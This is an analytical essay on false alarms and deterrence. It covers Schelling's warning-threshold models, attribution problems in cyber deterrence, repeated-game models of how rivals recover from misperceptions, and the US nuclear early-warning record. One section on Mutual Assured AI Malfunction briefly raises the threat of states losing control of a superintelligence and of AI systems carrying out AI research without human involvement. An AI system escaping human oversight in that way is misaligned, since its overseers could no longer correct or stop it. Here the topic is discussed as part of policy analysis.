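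The dividing line is easy to derive. Let h be the value of a successful surprise attack (0.5 in the table), and let P be the chance that B attacks although it means to hold back. If A attacks, it gets h with probability 1 − P and otherwise 0. If A holds back, it gets 1 with probability 1 − P and −h with probability P. Holding back is better when

(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h, which simplifies to P < 1 − h.

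When h is 0.5, fear adds no danger if P is 49% but makes war certain if P is 51%. Schelling also tried a version in which the sides take turns, with each turn representing one more round of "he thinks that I think". Adding turns made no difference as long as the overall chance of an irrational attack stayed the same.

This result depends on both sides knowing the chances and choosing by calculation. A nervous householder, by contrast, becomes a little more likely to shoot out of fear, and the burglar notices and becomes more likely to shoot too. Schelling asked how a rational player could similarly decide to attack "somewhat more probably" than before, and answered that a warning system makes it possible.

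### A base rate made of the other side's mistakes

In Schelling's second model, each side's warning system has a reliability (hit rate) R and a probability F of producing a false alarm that leads that side to attack by mistake. (Schelling uses the letter B for F, but here B is a defender.) A false alarm in this model starts a war, whereas A and B have so far only dispersed their aircraft. F increases with R according to a function F = f(R), which is in effect the ROC curve with its axes swapped.

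B's total chance of attacking, P_B, combines its false alarms with any attack it makes for other reasons. A takes P_B and B's reliability as given and picks the point on its own curve with the highest expected payoff. Schelling's solution is

f′(R_A) = P_B h (1 − F_A) / [(1 − P_B)(1 − h(1 − R_B)) − P_B h (1 − R_A)]

where f′ is the number of extra false alarms that A accepts for one extra hit. Its reciprocal is the likelihood ratio at A's threshold. When attacks and mistakes are both rare, the equation reduces to approximately

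likelihood ratio at A's threshold = [(1 − P_B) / P_B] × [(1 − h(1 − R_B)) / h].

This has the same form as the rule for a single defender, with a base rate in the first bracket and a ratio of losses in the second, but the base rate now includes B's false alarms. When B lowers its threshold, A faces more mistaken attacks and has a reason to lower its own threshold. If A does so, the base rate for B rises.

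The second bracket can work in the opposite direction. A mistaken attack by A does A less harm if it catches B by surprise. If B's lower threshold makes B much harder to surprise, A has more to lose from a mistake and a reason to raise its own threshold. Schelling allowed that this effect could sometimes outweigh the fear.

### When adjustment settles down

Let s_A be the amount by which A's best F rises when B's F rises by one unit, and let s_B be the same for B. Suppose both sides have settled on their thresholds and something then pushes F_A up by a small amount x. B responds by raising F_B by s_B x, and A responds by raising F_A by s_A s_B x. If s_A and s_B are positive, their product plays the same role as the loop gain, so the disturbance fades if the product is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

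The same product determines how far a lasting change will spread. Suppose A's new government thinks missed attacks are worse than its predecessor did, so that it would raise F_A by x even if B did nothing. Once both sides have settled again,

ΔF_A = x + s_A ΔF_B and ΔF_B = s_B ΔF_A, so ΔF_A = x / (1 − s_A s_B).

The product appears in the denominator because part of A's final change is a response to its own earlier changes, fed back through B. The loop gain, by contrast, is calculated for fixed thresholds, so a pair could have a loop gain well below 1 and still gradually develop problems as each side revises its settings.

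All this assumes that each side can see the other's current setting and reacts to it without trying to predict the other's next move, which Schelling calls parametric behaviour. He also considers a tacit game, in which each side knows how the other's sensors work but not what orders its officers have about interpreting them, so each must choose a threshold without seeing the other's. Any pair of thresholds at which mutual adjustment would stop is also an equilibrium of this game, since neither side could do better by changing its own threshold alone. There may be several such pairs. Where the sides end up by adjusting step by step depends on their starting point and any shocks along the way, while sides that choose in secret have to guess which pair the other has in mind.

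### Thresholds that are too sensitive for both sides

Neither kind of behaviour leads to the thresholds that the two sides would choose together. When A lowers its threshold, it weighs its extra false alarms against its extra hits, but leaves out the harm to B when a false alarm leads to an attack. Schelling compares this to producers whose output imposes costs on each other.

The worked case can show how large the effect might be. Suppose again that the sensors have a d′ of 3 and that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. Deliberate attacks occur on 4 occasions in 10,000, and one false alarm in 20 leads to a mistaken attack on the other side. Each side's base rate is then 0.0004 plus 0.05 times the other's false alarm rate. These numbers are also invented, and they leave out the effect of alerts on the other side's sensors. The table gives results for each side per million occasions.

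| How the sides choose | Threshold | Hit rate | Attacks suffered | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each ignores the other's mistakes | 2.57 | 67% | 652 | 218 | 5,000 | 27,000 |
| Each adjusts to the other | 2.28 | 77% | 969 | 228 | 11,400 | 34,000 |
| Both use the threshold that is best for the pair | 2.90 | 54% | 493 | 227 | 1,900 | 25,000 |

Mutual adjustment more than doubles the false alarms. Each side's threshold of 2.28 is the correct response to the other's, yet both sides would do better if neither accounted for the other's mistakes. Both would do better still with thresholds of 2.90. Each would then detect only 54% of attacks, but the number it misses would be about the same as at 2.28, because it would face only half as many attacks.

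The better pair of thresholds is hard to keep. If B stayed at 2.90, A could quietly move to 2.50 and cut its costs by about an eighth, while B's costs would rise by 40%. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if both defect than if neither does.

Poor sensors make the spiral much worse. With a d′ of 3, each reaction slope is about 0.51 at the resting point, so their product is 0.26 and a lasting change on one side grows by about a third. With a d′ of 2 and everything else the same, each slope is about 0.85, and mutual adjustment raises the false alarm rate from 0.45% to 7.7%.

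### Paying for the opponent's radar

Schelling's third possibility is that the sides negotiate. In his model, if they are identical and must accept identical systems, they do best with no warning systems at all. One side's gain from surprise equals the other's loss, so misses cancel out across the pair and only the frequency of war matters. The worked case gives a less extreme answer because a miss there hurts one side without benefiting the other. Schelling makes an exception if a successful surprise would be worth more than peace, because both sides would then need some warning to keep surprise attacks from being worthwhile. A side less likely to attack deliberately might also want to keep some warning, or ask for compensation for giving it up.

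Any such bargain is difficult to enforce. A threshold consists largely of instructions about how long to wait and what risks to accept in an emergency, and inspectors can't check these as easily as they can count radars, so one side may not discover that the other has cheated until a war begins.

Schelling therefore thought that opponents might have to work on the equipment instead, and that a side could gain by paying for its opponent's equipment. In his first model, A has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally and B has a 60% chance. Holding back is worth 0.12 to A and attacking is worth 0.2, so A would attack. B knows this and attacks too, and both get 0. If B's radar is good enough that A can never surprise it, attacking is worth nothing to A, while holding back is worth 0.08. Both sides then hold back, and A is better off for having lost its ability to surprise B. Schelling compares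 A and B to distrustful business partners who each put a padlock on the vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they cannot do business.

Better equipment does not always make the two sides safer. Even if a new warning system produces fewer false alarms at every hit rate, it may also change how many more false alarms come with each extra hit. The sides may then reset their thresholds in a way that produces more false alarms than before. Schelling called such improvements "perverse" from the two sides' joint point of view.

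A third armed party, C, complicates any bargain between A and B, because they have less reason to relax if C might attack. They can still gain by becoming less ready to shoot at each other. In Schelling's example, two armed watchmen patrolling the same dark building would both be safer if each were a little slower to fire. He also mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on how a mischievous outsider could start a war between two suspicious powers with an attack of unclear origin.

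### When the defender does not know who attacked

Unclear authorship is common in computer attacks. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, model a defender that faces several possible attackers and receives an imperfect signal about whether one of them has struck and which. The defender retaliates against a suspect when the benefit of punishing a guilty party exceeds the chance that this suspect is innocent, with the cost of punishing an innocent party set at 1. If the benefit is 0.25, for instance, the defender must be at least 75% sure. It therefore has a suspicion threshold for each suspect, and can make three kinds of mistake:

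- A false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported what looked like a Russian attempt to break into its voter database. Hackers hired by the party's Michigan branch were running a test.
- A detection failure, which is a miss. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while Iran blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage.
- Misidentification. In 1998 American investigators blamed Iraq for intrusions into military computers, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to come from. The culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

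Because a defender can blame the wrong attacker, one attacker's behavior affects the risk to others, even if they have nothing to do with each other. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less, so the others can attack at less risk. A notorious attacker is also a useful one to impersonate. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

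Fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence in this model, because each alarm becomes more believable and the defender more willing to act on it. Detecting more attacks also helps if the new signals clearly identify the culprit, or if detection has no effect on identification. But a detected attack that the defender cannot attribute to the culprit may be worse than a missed one, because it makes the signals that other attackers produce harder to interpret.

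Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case in which Iran tries to deter Israel and Saudi Arabia and needs to be 75% sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks. It is 76% sure when a signal points to Israel and certain when one points to Saudi Arabia. Iran then improves its detection so that it catches every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran is now only 38% sure when a signal points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating after those signals. Saudi Arabia then begins to attack at every opportunity, which leaves Iran only 62% sure when a signal points to Israel. Iran stops retaliating after those signals too, and both opponents attack whenever they can.

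Better evidence can lead to more attacks, even with a single attacker. Suppose the United States retaliates against North Korea only if it is at least 50% sure that North Korea attacked. Its sensors raise an alarm after three quarters of North Korean attacks, and a quarter of the time when there is no attack. In equilibrium, North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, which they find in a quarter of attacks. An alarm without the snippet now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States is less willing to act on it. The snippet turns up too rarely to deter North Korea by itself, and the rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third.

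A defender can avoid some of these problems by committing in advance to a policy of retaliation. Each attacker then attacks no more often than before, and usually less. But as deterrence improves, a larger share of the remaining alarms is false, so the best policy may ignore some signals the defender would otherwise have acted on. In an example in the 2018 draft of *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, commitment raises the chance of retaliation from one half to three quarters after a strong signal and cuts it from one half to zero after a weak one.

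These attackers weigh what they could gain against the risk of punishment, and none of them strikes out of fear. A defender therefore makes itself safer by becoming readier to retaliate. In Schelling's model, the main danger comes from opponents who fear an attack, and a readier defender frightens them more. Which model fits better depends on whether the opponent is opportunistic or frightened, and a government may not know which it faces.

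### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

Uncertainty about an opponent's motives matters a great deal to one proposal for how rival states might restrain each other's AI programmes. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project first, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage anyone from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

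The scheme needs a threshold for when a rival's project is dangerous enough to sabotage. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes that the state's project poses an unacceptable risk. The most suspicious rival therefore sets the threshold for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed, and warn that even a tenfold overall speed-up would compress a decade of progress into a year.

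The proposed ladder of responses rises from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Each step should have its own threshold under the rule for a single defender, because a mistaken missile strike does far more harm than a mistaken attempt to slow a training run. The same rule implies that states will use the least harmful and most deniable methods on the weakest evidence.

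In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the critic Jason Ross Arnold describes a possible false alarm. The United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is racing ahead, when China is preparing a national cloud computing service. Washington carries out its sabotage plans, and China may retaliate. Failing to detect a real advance could be as serious. Chips and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but progress may come from new algorithms, and Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. He also fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to attack first. Schelling's first model suggests that such a spiral need not start if the advantage of striking first is small and both sides know the risks. Neither condition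 looks secure here, since the prize may be enormous and states hide their progress.

Covert sabotage is also hard for the victim to distinguish from ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. That unpredictability could also make an ordinary failure look like sabotage, and the state running the training might retaliate against a rival that had done nothing.

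Other critics doubt that a workable threshold exists. Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the attack itself is a clear red line. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that automated AI research is a poor trigger because it may be very close to both acceptable software work and a decisive advantage. A rival could also approach the trigger in steps too small to justify a response. MIRI also finds the plan circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they cannot tell when to carry out the threat. It would put the threshold earlier, at chip manufacture or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to see. However, a ban at that point would also stop harmless and useful work.

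Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that mistaken sabotage is a risk of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to respond, and they see inspections and talks as ways to make the threshold more precise. They don't think it must be precise from the start. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test exactly how destructive it would have to be. They argue that if talks fail, mild early sabotage can serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far.

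The first reply is right that states would have reasons to sabotage each other even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend that states build a larger arsenal of cyberattacks against AI projects. When sabotage is cheaper and less visible, a state loses less by acting on a false alarm, which favours a lower threshold unless inspections improve the evidence enough to compensate. Ambiguity is also a problem, because Schelling's reassuring result holds only when each side knows how likely the other is to attack. And early sabotage can serve as a warning only if the victim recognises it as sabotage and can guess who did it and why. Hendrycks and Khoja say that deterrence does not depend on attribution. That may be true of the general fear of sabotage, but a victim can easily misread an anonymous warning.

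Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that a state gains little by giving in to a threat of sabotage, since halting its own programme leaves it about as badly off as having the programme sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat could still push a determined state towards less dangerous research methods and make it spend money on protection. Two of these critics have since proposed alternatives that rely on resilience. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to make the AI ecosystem harder to disrupt, and Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would lose less by missing the signs of one, so it could wait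 for stronger evidence before acting.

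## Can two sides return to calm after a false alarm?

Opponents who watch each other for years can learn from their past interactions. If B answers A's false alarm with its own alert, A has to decide how much to hold that against B, and for how long. Game theorists study this problem with repeated games in which each side sometimes misreads the other's last move.

### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Most of this work uses the prisoner's dilemma. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* describes these payoffs as the most common in the literature: two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while its victim gets 0. For two defenders, cooperating could mean standing down and defecting could mean going on a threatening alert.

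Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the 1980s. But suppose A and B both play it, and in round 1 A mistakes B's cooperation for defection.

| Round | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | A misreads B's move |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | A answers a defection that never happened |
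| 3 | cooperates | defects | B answers A's real defection |
| 4 | defects | cooperates | A answers B's real defection |

The two sides keep taking turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake, according to course notes from the University of Helsinki (2011). The second mistake is as likely to make things worse as better. If B misreads A's defection in round 4 as cooperation, both cooperate in round 5 and the feud ends. If A misreads B's cooperation in round 4 as defection, both defect in round 5 and keep defecting until a third mistake. In the long run, the two sides spend a quarter of the time both cooperating, half taking turns defecting, and a quarter both defecting. Each side cooperates half the time and earns an average of 2.25 per round, instead of the 3 it would earn if both always cooperated.

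Two defenders playing tit-for-tat will defect on half their moves in the long run, however rarely they misread each other, because it takes a mistake to end a feud as well as to start one. If each side misreads 1% of moves, a mistake happens about every 50 rounds. At 0.1%, feuds start a tenth as often but last ten times as long. The formula for chains of alerts gives the same result. If m is the chance of misreading a move, a defection raises the chance that the other side defects next from m to 1 − m, so the response rate is 1 − 2m. The long-run rate of defection is the spontaneous rate, m, divided by 1 minus the response rate, or m / 2m, which is one half whenever m is above zero. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, likewise found that tit-for-tat does drastically worse at arbitrarily low levels of noise.

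The figure of one half assumes that players misread cooperation and defection equally often. For a real detector with false alarm rate F and miss rate M, the share of cooperation is M / (M + F). A miss can end a feud, so two strict retaliators that never missed a hostile move would eventually stop cooperating altogether. Lowering the threshold raises F and lowers M, so such a pair starts more feuds and ends fewer.

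People have similar trouble. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, by Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar, reports experiments in which noise reduced cooperation when a participant's partner played strict tit-for-tat. The paper recommends generosity.

### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation but also forgives some defections at random. Let q be the share it forgives. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but an opponent could exploit it if q were too high. Two forms of exploitation set the limit for the payoffs above:

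- An opponent could defect once and then cooperate. It gets 5 in the first round. In the second it gets 3 if forgiven and 0 if not, for a total of 5 + 3q. Cooperating twice would have earned 6, so the trick fails if q is at most 1/3.
- An opponent could defect every time. It gets 5 when forgiven and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 4q. Steady cooperation earns 3, so this fails if q is at most 1/2.

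The generous player can therefore forgive one defection in three. In general, if T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for being the victim, the highest safe forgiveness rate is the smaller of

1 − (T − R) / (R − S) and (R − P) / (T − P).

Forgiving a third of defections cuts the response rate from almost 1 to about 2/3. A misreading then causes about three defections in total, and feuds die out. If each side misreads 1% of moves, both cooperate about 98% of the time. Molander also concluded that a player can show some unconditional generosity without risking exploitation.

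Whether forgiveness is safe depends on the payoffs. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) studies a version of the game in which the players take turns. Noise makes forgiveness essential there, but forgiveness fails if cooperation is not valuable enough or if exploiters already dominate the population. The Grim strategy, at the other extreme, never cooperates again after one defection, so noise eventually makes it defect permanently, even against a friendly opponent.

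A player that knows it made the mistake can also be contrite, which means accepting the other side's retaliation without answering it. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster against players that have. In that work, noise means errors in carrying out a choice, which a player can notice. Similarly, if A traces its alarm to a faulty sensor, it knows the mistake was its own and can let B's answering alert pass. But if B misread something harmless that A did, A made no mistake and can only be generous.

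### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

Tit-for-tat players never ask what kind of opponent they face. Governments do, and a single alarming reading can change their view of a rival for years. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, separate three kinds of uncertainty:

- Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or is able to do.
- Misperception is imperfect observation of what the other side does.
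- Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it now trusts you.

The game has the same structure as Schelling's one-shot models, in which peace is the best outcome for both sides. Each side is either "normal", meaning it wants peace if the other does, or "bad", meaning it is always hostile. A normal side gets 1 from mutual peace and 0 from mutual conflict. It gets h if it is hostile to a peaceful opponent, and loses l if it is peaceful and the opponent is hostile. Schelling's table is the case where h and l are both 0.5.

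A moves first and B responds to what it thinks it saw. With probability m, B misperceives a peaceful move as hostile. It never makes the opposite mistake. If both sides start with the same level of mistrust and m is below h / (1 + l), the game has one equilibrium, which takes one of three forms:

- Peaceful: a normal A moves peacefully, and a normal B stays peaceful whatever it reads.
- Escalatory: a normal A moves peacefully, and a normal B copies what it reads, so it is hostile after a misperception.
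- Conflictual: both are hostile.

Two cut-offs decide which form applies. After a hostile reading, B stays peaceful only if the chance that A was really hostile is below 1 / [1 + l / (1 − h)], which is 50% with Schelling's numbers. If A expects B to copy what it reads, it moves peacefully only if the chance that B is bad is below

1 / [1 + l / (1 − m(1 + l))].

With Schelling's numbers and m at 1%, this second cut-off is 66%, compared with 50% if the two sides moved at the same time. Taking turns therefore makes peace easier when misperceptions are rare, because A knows that B will almost certainly answer peace with peace and always answer hostility with hostility.

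Moderately reliable readings can cause more mistaken hostility than either good or bad ones. Suppose each side initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is bad. After a hostile reading, B puts the chance that A is bad at

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9m).

If the false alarm rate m is 1%, this probability is 92%, and B responds with hostility. If m is 12%, it is 48%, and B ignores the reading. The switch comes at about 11%. Below that rate, B wrongly retaliates against a share m of peaceful moves, while just above it, B never does. Improving a detector's false alarm rate from 12% to 10% could therefore raise the share of peaceful moves that B answers with hostility from zero to 10%. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this effect "so-so signals are worst" and credit James Fearon with emphasising it. The effect concerns how often B retaliates, not how well B does overall, since a B that ignores its detector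 is defenceless against an A that really is bad.

### Does the other side know about the mistake?

Acemoglu and Wolitzky then repeat the game indefinitely, with the two sides taking turns to move first. Each side is either normal or bad, and its type never changes. What happens after a misperception depends on whether the misread side learns of it.

Suppose first that both sides always see each other's readings. A makes a peaceful first move, and B misreads it as hostile. With mistrust at 10% and m at 1%, B is now 92% sure that A is bad, so it is hostile when its own turn comes. But A saw the misreading and knows that even a normal B would now be hostile, so B's hostility doesn't change A's view of B. A keeps making peaceful moves until B reads one correctly, and B has a 99% chance of doing so on the next try. Since a bad side never makes a peaceful move, B then knows that A is normal and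 becomes peaceful too. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal sides always reach lasting peace in this version, however unlucky they are at the start.

Now suppose that only B sees its own reading, which makes the mistake a private misperception. B is hostile on its next turn, as before. A can't tell whether B is bad, B misread A, or A is misreading B now. A puts the chance that B is bad at 85%, above the 66% cut-off, so it becomes hostile too. B expected even a normal A to respond to hostility with hostility, so it learns nothing from this and remains hostile. Neither side ever gets evidence that would change its mind, so two normal sides stay in conflict forever.

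This trap arises only when misperceptions are rare. If m were 5%, A would put the chance that B is bad at only 53% and would try another peaceful move, because a mistake is a more plausible explanation when mistakes are common. The trap is also uncommon when m is small, because in this version it starts with a misreading of the first move, which happens with probability m. Once a side correctly reads one peaceful move, it knows for certain that the other is normal and will keep making peaceful moves itself.

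Acemoglu and Wolitzky think private misperceptions are the more realistic kind, because a country seldom knows whether a rival considers its military budget normal or provocative, or whether the rival blames a border skirmish on a lieutenant acting rashly or a change of policy. In 2022, most Americans thought House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan was consistent with the status quo, while China saw it as a major escalation.

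In deterrence, too, it matters whether both sides can see a breach. Schelling argued that a tripwire, a fixed limit on what a defender will tolerate, could deter an opponent that takes a little more each time. Wolitzky later found that this can work if both sides can see when the limit has been passed, honest behaviour seldom passes it, and both sides are patient. If only the defender can see a breach, it has an incentive to excuse it as bad luck, which gives the opponent less reason to respect the limit.

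### Conflicts that end and start again

The third version first appeared in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Conflict* (2014). Misperceptions are again private, but each side remembers only its latest reading. It is as if a new generation made each move, knowing whether relations are currently hostile but not how they became so.

Shorter memory makes recovery possible. In the first few periods, hostility is strong evidence that the other side is bad, because there have been few chances for a misreading. As time passes, a single misreading could have started the conflict at more points, so hostility becomes weaker evidence. Eventually, the side whose turn it is concludes that the conflict may well have started by accident and risks a peaceful move. If both sides are normal, peace usually returns and lasts until the next misreading.

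With Schelling's payoffs, the model gives the following results for two normal sides.

| Chance of misreading a peaceful move | Periods between attempts at peace, 10% mistrust | Share of periods with conflict | Periods between attempts at peace, 30% mistrust | Share of periods with conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | 7.4% | 6 | 16% |
| 1% | 6 | 3.4% | 25 | 12% |
| 0.1% | 58 | 2.9% | 242 | 11% |
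| 0.01% | 572 | 2.8% | 2,412 | 11% |

Lowering the rate of misperception from 1% to 0.01% hardly reduces the amount of conflict, because conflicts start less often but each one does more damage to trust and lasts longer. Lowering mistrust from 30% to 10% reduces conflict far more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that conflict disappears if both mistrust and misperception go to zero, but not if only misperception does.

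They give Colombia as an example of such cycles. Its Liberal and Conservative parties fought civil wars on and off from 1851 to 1902 and again from the 1940s. Hard-liners negotiated the power-sharing deal that followed in 1957, so softer attitudes do not easily explain the peace. The case fits the model, but wars also stop because the money runs out or one side is losing, and one country's history is not enough to separate these causes.

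### How common are tragic spirals?

The political scientist Andrew Kydd had reached a more reassuring conclusion. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) showed that an arms build-up can make even a rational rival with no psychological bias more fearful. It also showed that some states will hold back to signal that they mean no harm, especially if they are weak or would lose a lot from an arms race or a war. In a 2005 book, he argued that tragic spirals, in which both sides want only security, are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts". He reasoned that accurate information about an opponent is more common than misleading information, so most spirals involve at least one aggressive side.

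Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this holds for one-shot games but not for all repeated ones. Their own model with full memory and private misperceptions mostly supports Kydd. With 10% mistrust and m at 1%, there is a 19% chance that at least one side is bad, and a 0.8% chance that both are normal but fall into the trap. So only about 4% of lasting conflicts are tragic, and that share shrinks as sensors improve.

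One-period memory gives a different answer. When mistrust is low and misperceptions are rare, the chance that two normal sides are in conflict rises from zero to about l times the level of mistrust over each cycle, so it averages half of that. The chance that at least one side is bad is about twice the level of mistrust, and such pairs are in conflict nearly all the time. The tragic share of all conflict is therefore about

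l / (4 + l),

however good the sensors are. If l is 0.5, the share is 11%, and Kydd is still right that tragic conflicts are a minority. If l is 4, they are half of all conflict, and if l is 10, they are 71%. How much a side would lose by being caught off guard matters more here than how often it misreads its opponent, and a government that fears a disarming nuclear strike would put l very high.

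### Impatient players and fixed types

The permanent trap depends heavily on the assumption that players care only about the current period. In the example, A is 85% sure that B is bad, so a peaceful move would lower A's expected payoff by about 0.27 in the current period. But the move would almost certainly restore peace if B is normal, and that chance raises A's expected payoff by about 0.15 in each later period. Two later periods would be enough to offset the initial loss. A side that looked even a little way ahead would probably try the move, unless l were much higher than 0.5.

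Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that a far-sighted leader could break out of a trap, or could choose gestures that are hard to misread. They cite Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African rugby team's jersey at the 1995 World Cup, when many people still associated it with apartheid. But a far-sighted aggressor also has a reason to fake a peaceful gesture, which the bad types in their model never do. Kydd warns that the less a concession matters militarily, the more likely an aggressive state is to imitate it, so a convincing gesture must carry some risk.

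Assuming fixed types makes peace too secure in the model. In the versions with full memory, one correct reading of a peaceful move proves that the other side is normal and always will be. Real governments change, and their software can change overnight. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if types could change, beliefs would never settle and could stay far from the truth for long periods. The two sides might then fall into a trap at any point in their relationship, not just at the start.

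Their assumption that nobody mistakes a hostile move for a peaceful one seems less important. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti allowed both kinds of error in a 2013 model and still found that a permanent "war trap" could occur. Keeping m constant is a more serious omission for automated defenders, because when one side's alert changes the other's readings, misperceptions become more common just as both sides are trying to calm down.

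### When should an automated defender stand down?

An automated defender that treats every hostile response as fresh evidence behaves like A in the private trap. It would do better to record its own alerts and any harmless actions that could have looked threatening, and to discount hostility that follows them. Better still, the two sides could tell each other about misreadings, for instance through a hotline, which would make private misperceptions public.

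A defender that stores every hostile reading but cannot tell which ones came from misunderstandings may stay suspicious forever. One that keeps only the latest reading can recover from a false alarm, but it also loses good evidence that its opponent is peaceful. A sensible compromise is to give hostile readings less weight as they age while keeping well-established evidence of restraint, at least until the opponent's government or system changes.

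Designers time the next attempt at peace by how reliable they think their sensors are, so overconfidence prolongs conflict. Suppose both sides believe they misread 0.1% of peaceful moves when the true figure is 1%. With 10% mistrust, they will wait 58 periods between attempts when they should wait six, and the share of periods with conflict rises from 3.4% to about 25%.

An attacker can also use a fixed timetable to predict when the defender will lower its guard. In another version of their 2014 model, Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the sides can't tell how long they have been interacting. Each side then sometimes responds to hostility with peace, at random, much as in generous tit-for-tat. Conflicts therefore end at irregular intervals, which an attacker would find harder to predict.

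## What does the record of nuclear early warning show?

The United States and the Soviet Union watched each other for decades with satellites, radars and computers. Both systems raised false alarms, and some of the American ones sent bomber crews to their aircraft. But declassified documents contain no clear case in which one side's false alarm set off a false alarm on the other. The closest case was in November 1983, when Soviet commanders armed aircraft in East Germany during a NATO exercise. An American general advised against a counter-alert, and the United States did not raise one.

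### How often did the American system raise an alarm?

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), gives detailed counts for eighteen months. The United States handled warnings in three steps at the time. When a sensor detected a possible missile, duty officers at four command posts held a "missile display conference". If the head of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assessed the warnings, thought a threat was possible, more senior officers joined a "threat assessment conference", which could also order the first protective measures. The third step, a "missile attack conference", would have brought in the president.

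| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Each step had its own threshold, which fits the rule for a single defender when some reactions do more harm than others. A conference of duty officers does little harm, so the officers could hold thousands when there was no threat. They also held routine conferences when they moved or adjusted a sensor, so not all of the routine ones were false alarms. Computer and communication faults were a separate source of false warnings. NORAD kept no record of those before June 1980, though its spokesmen guessed that there were two or three a year.

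The four threat assessment conferences had different causes. In October 1979 a radar on the American west coast mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, a White House military assistant, got a phone call at four in the morning and, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. In March 1980 Soviet troops fired four submarine missiles in training, and the predicted path of one looked unusual. The other two alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began inside NORAD's computers. No threshold on the sensors' readings could have prevented those two, because the sensors had detected nothing.

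### Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree

American designers guarded against sensor errors with "dual phenomenology", the practice of checking an attack warning with two sensors that rely on different physical effects. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars then track the missile. A heat source that only resembles a rocket should not appear on radar as an object in flight.

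In the worked case, suppose defender A raises an alarm only when two independent sensors, each with a d′ of 3, both pass a threshold of 2.27. False alarms fall from about 11,700 per million occasions to about 140, but the hit rate falls from 77% to 59%. If A then lowers both thresholds to 1.8, the hit rate recovers to 78% and false alarms rise to about 1,300 per million, a ninth of the original number.

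Waiting for a second sensor to confirm a warning takes time. Hart and Goldwater put the flight of a land-based missile at about 30 minutes and expected the northern radars to detect it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile launched from a submarine could arrive much sooner. Having two sensors also doesn't protect against a fault in equipment that handles data from both, unless officers can check each sensor's readings directly.

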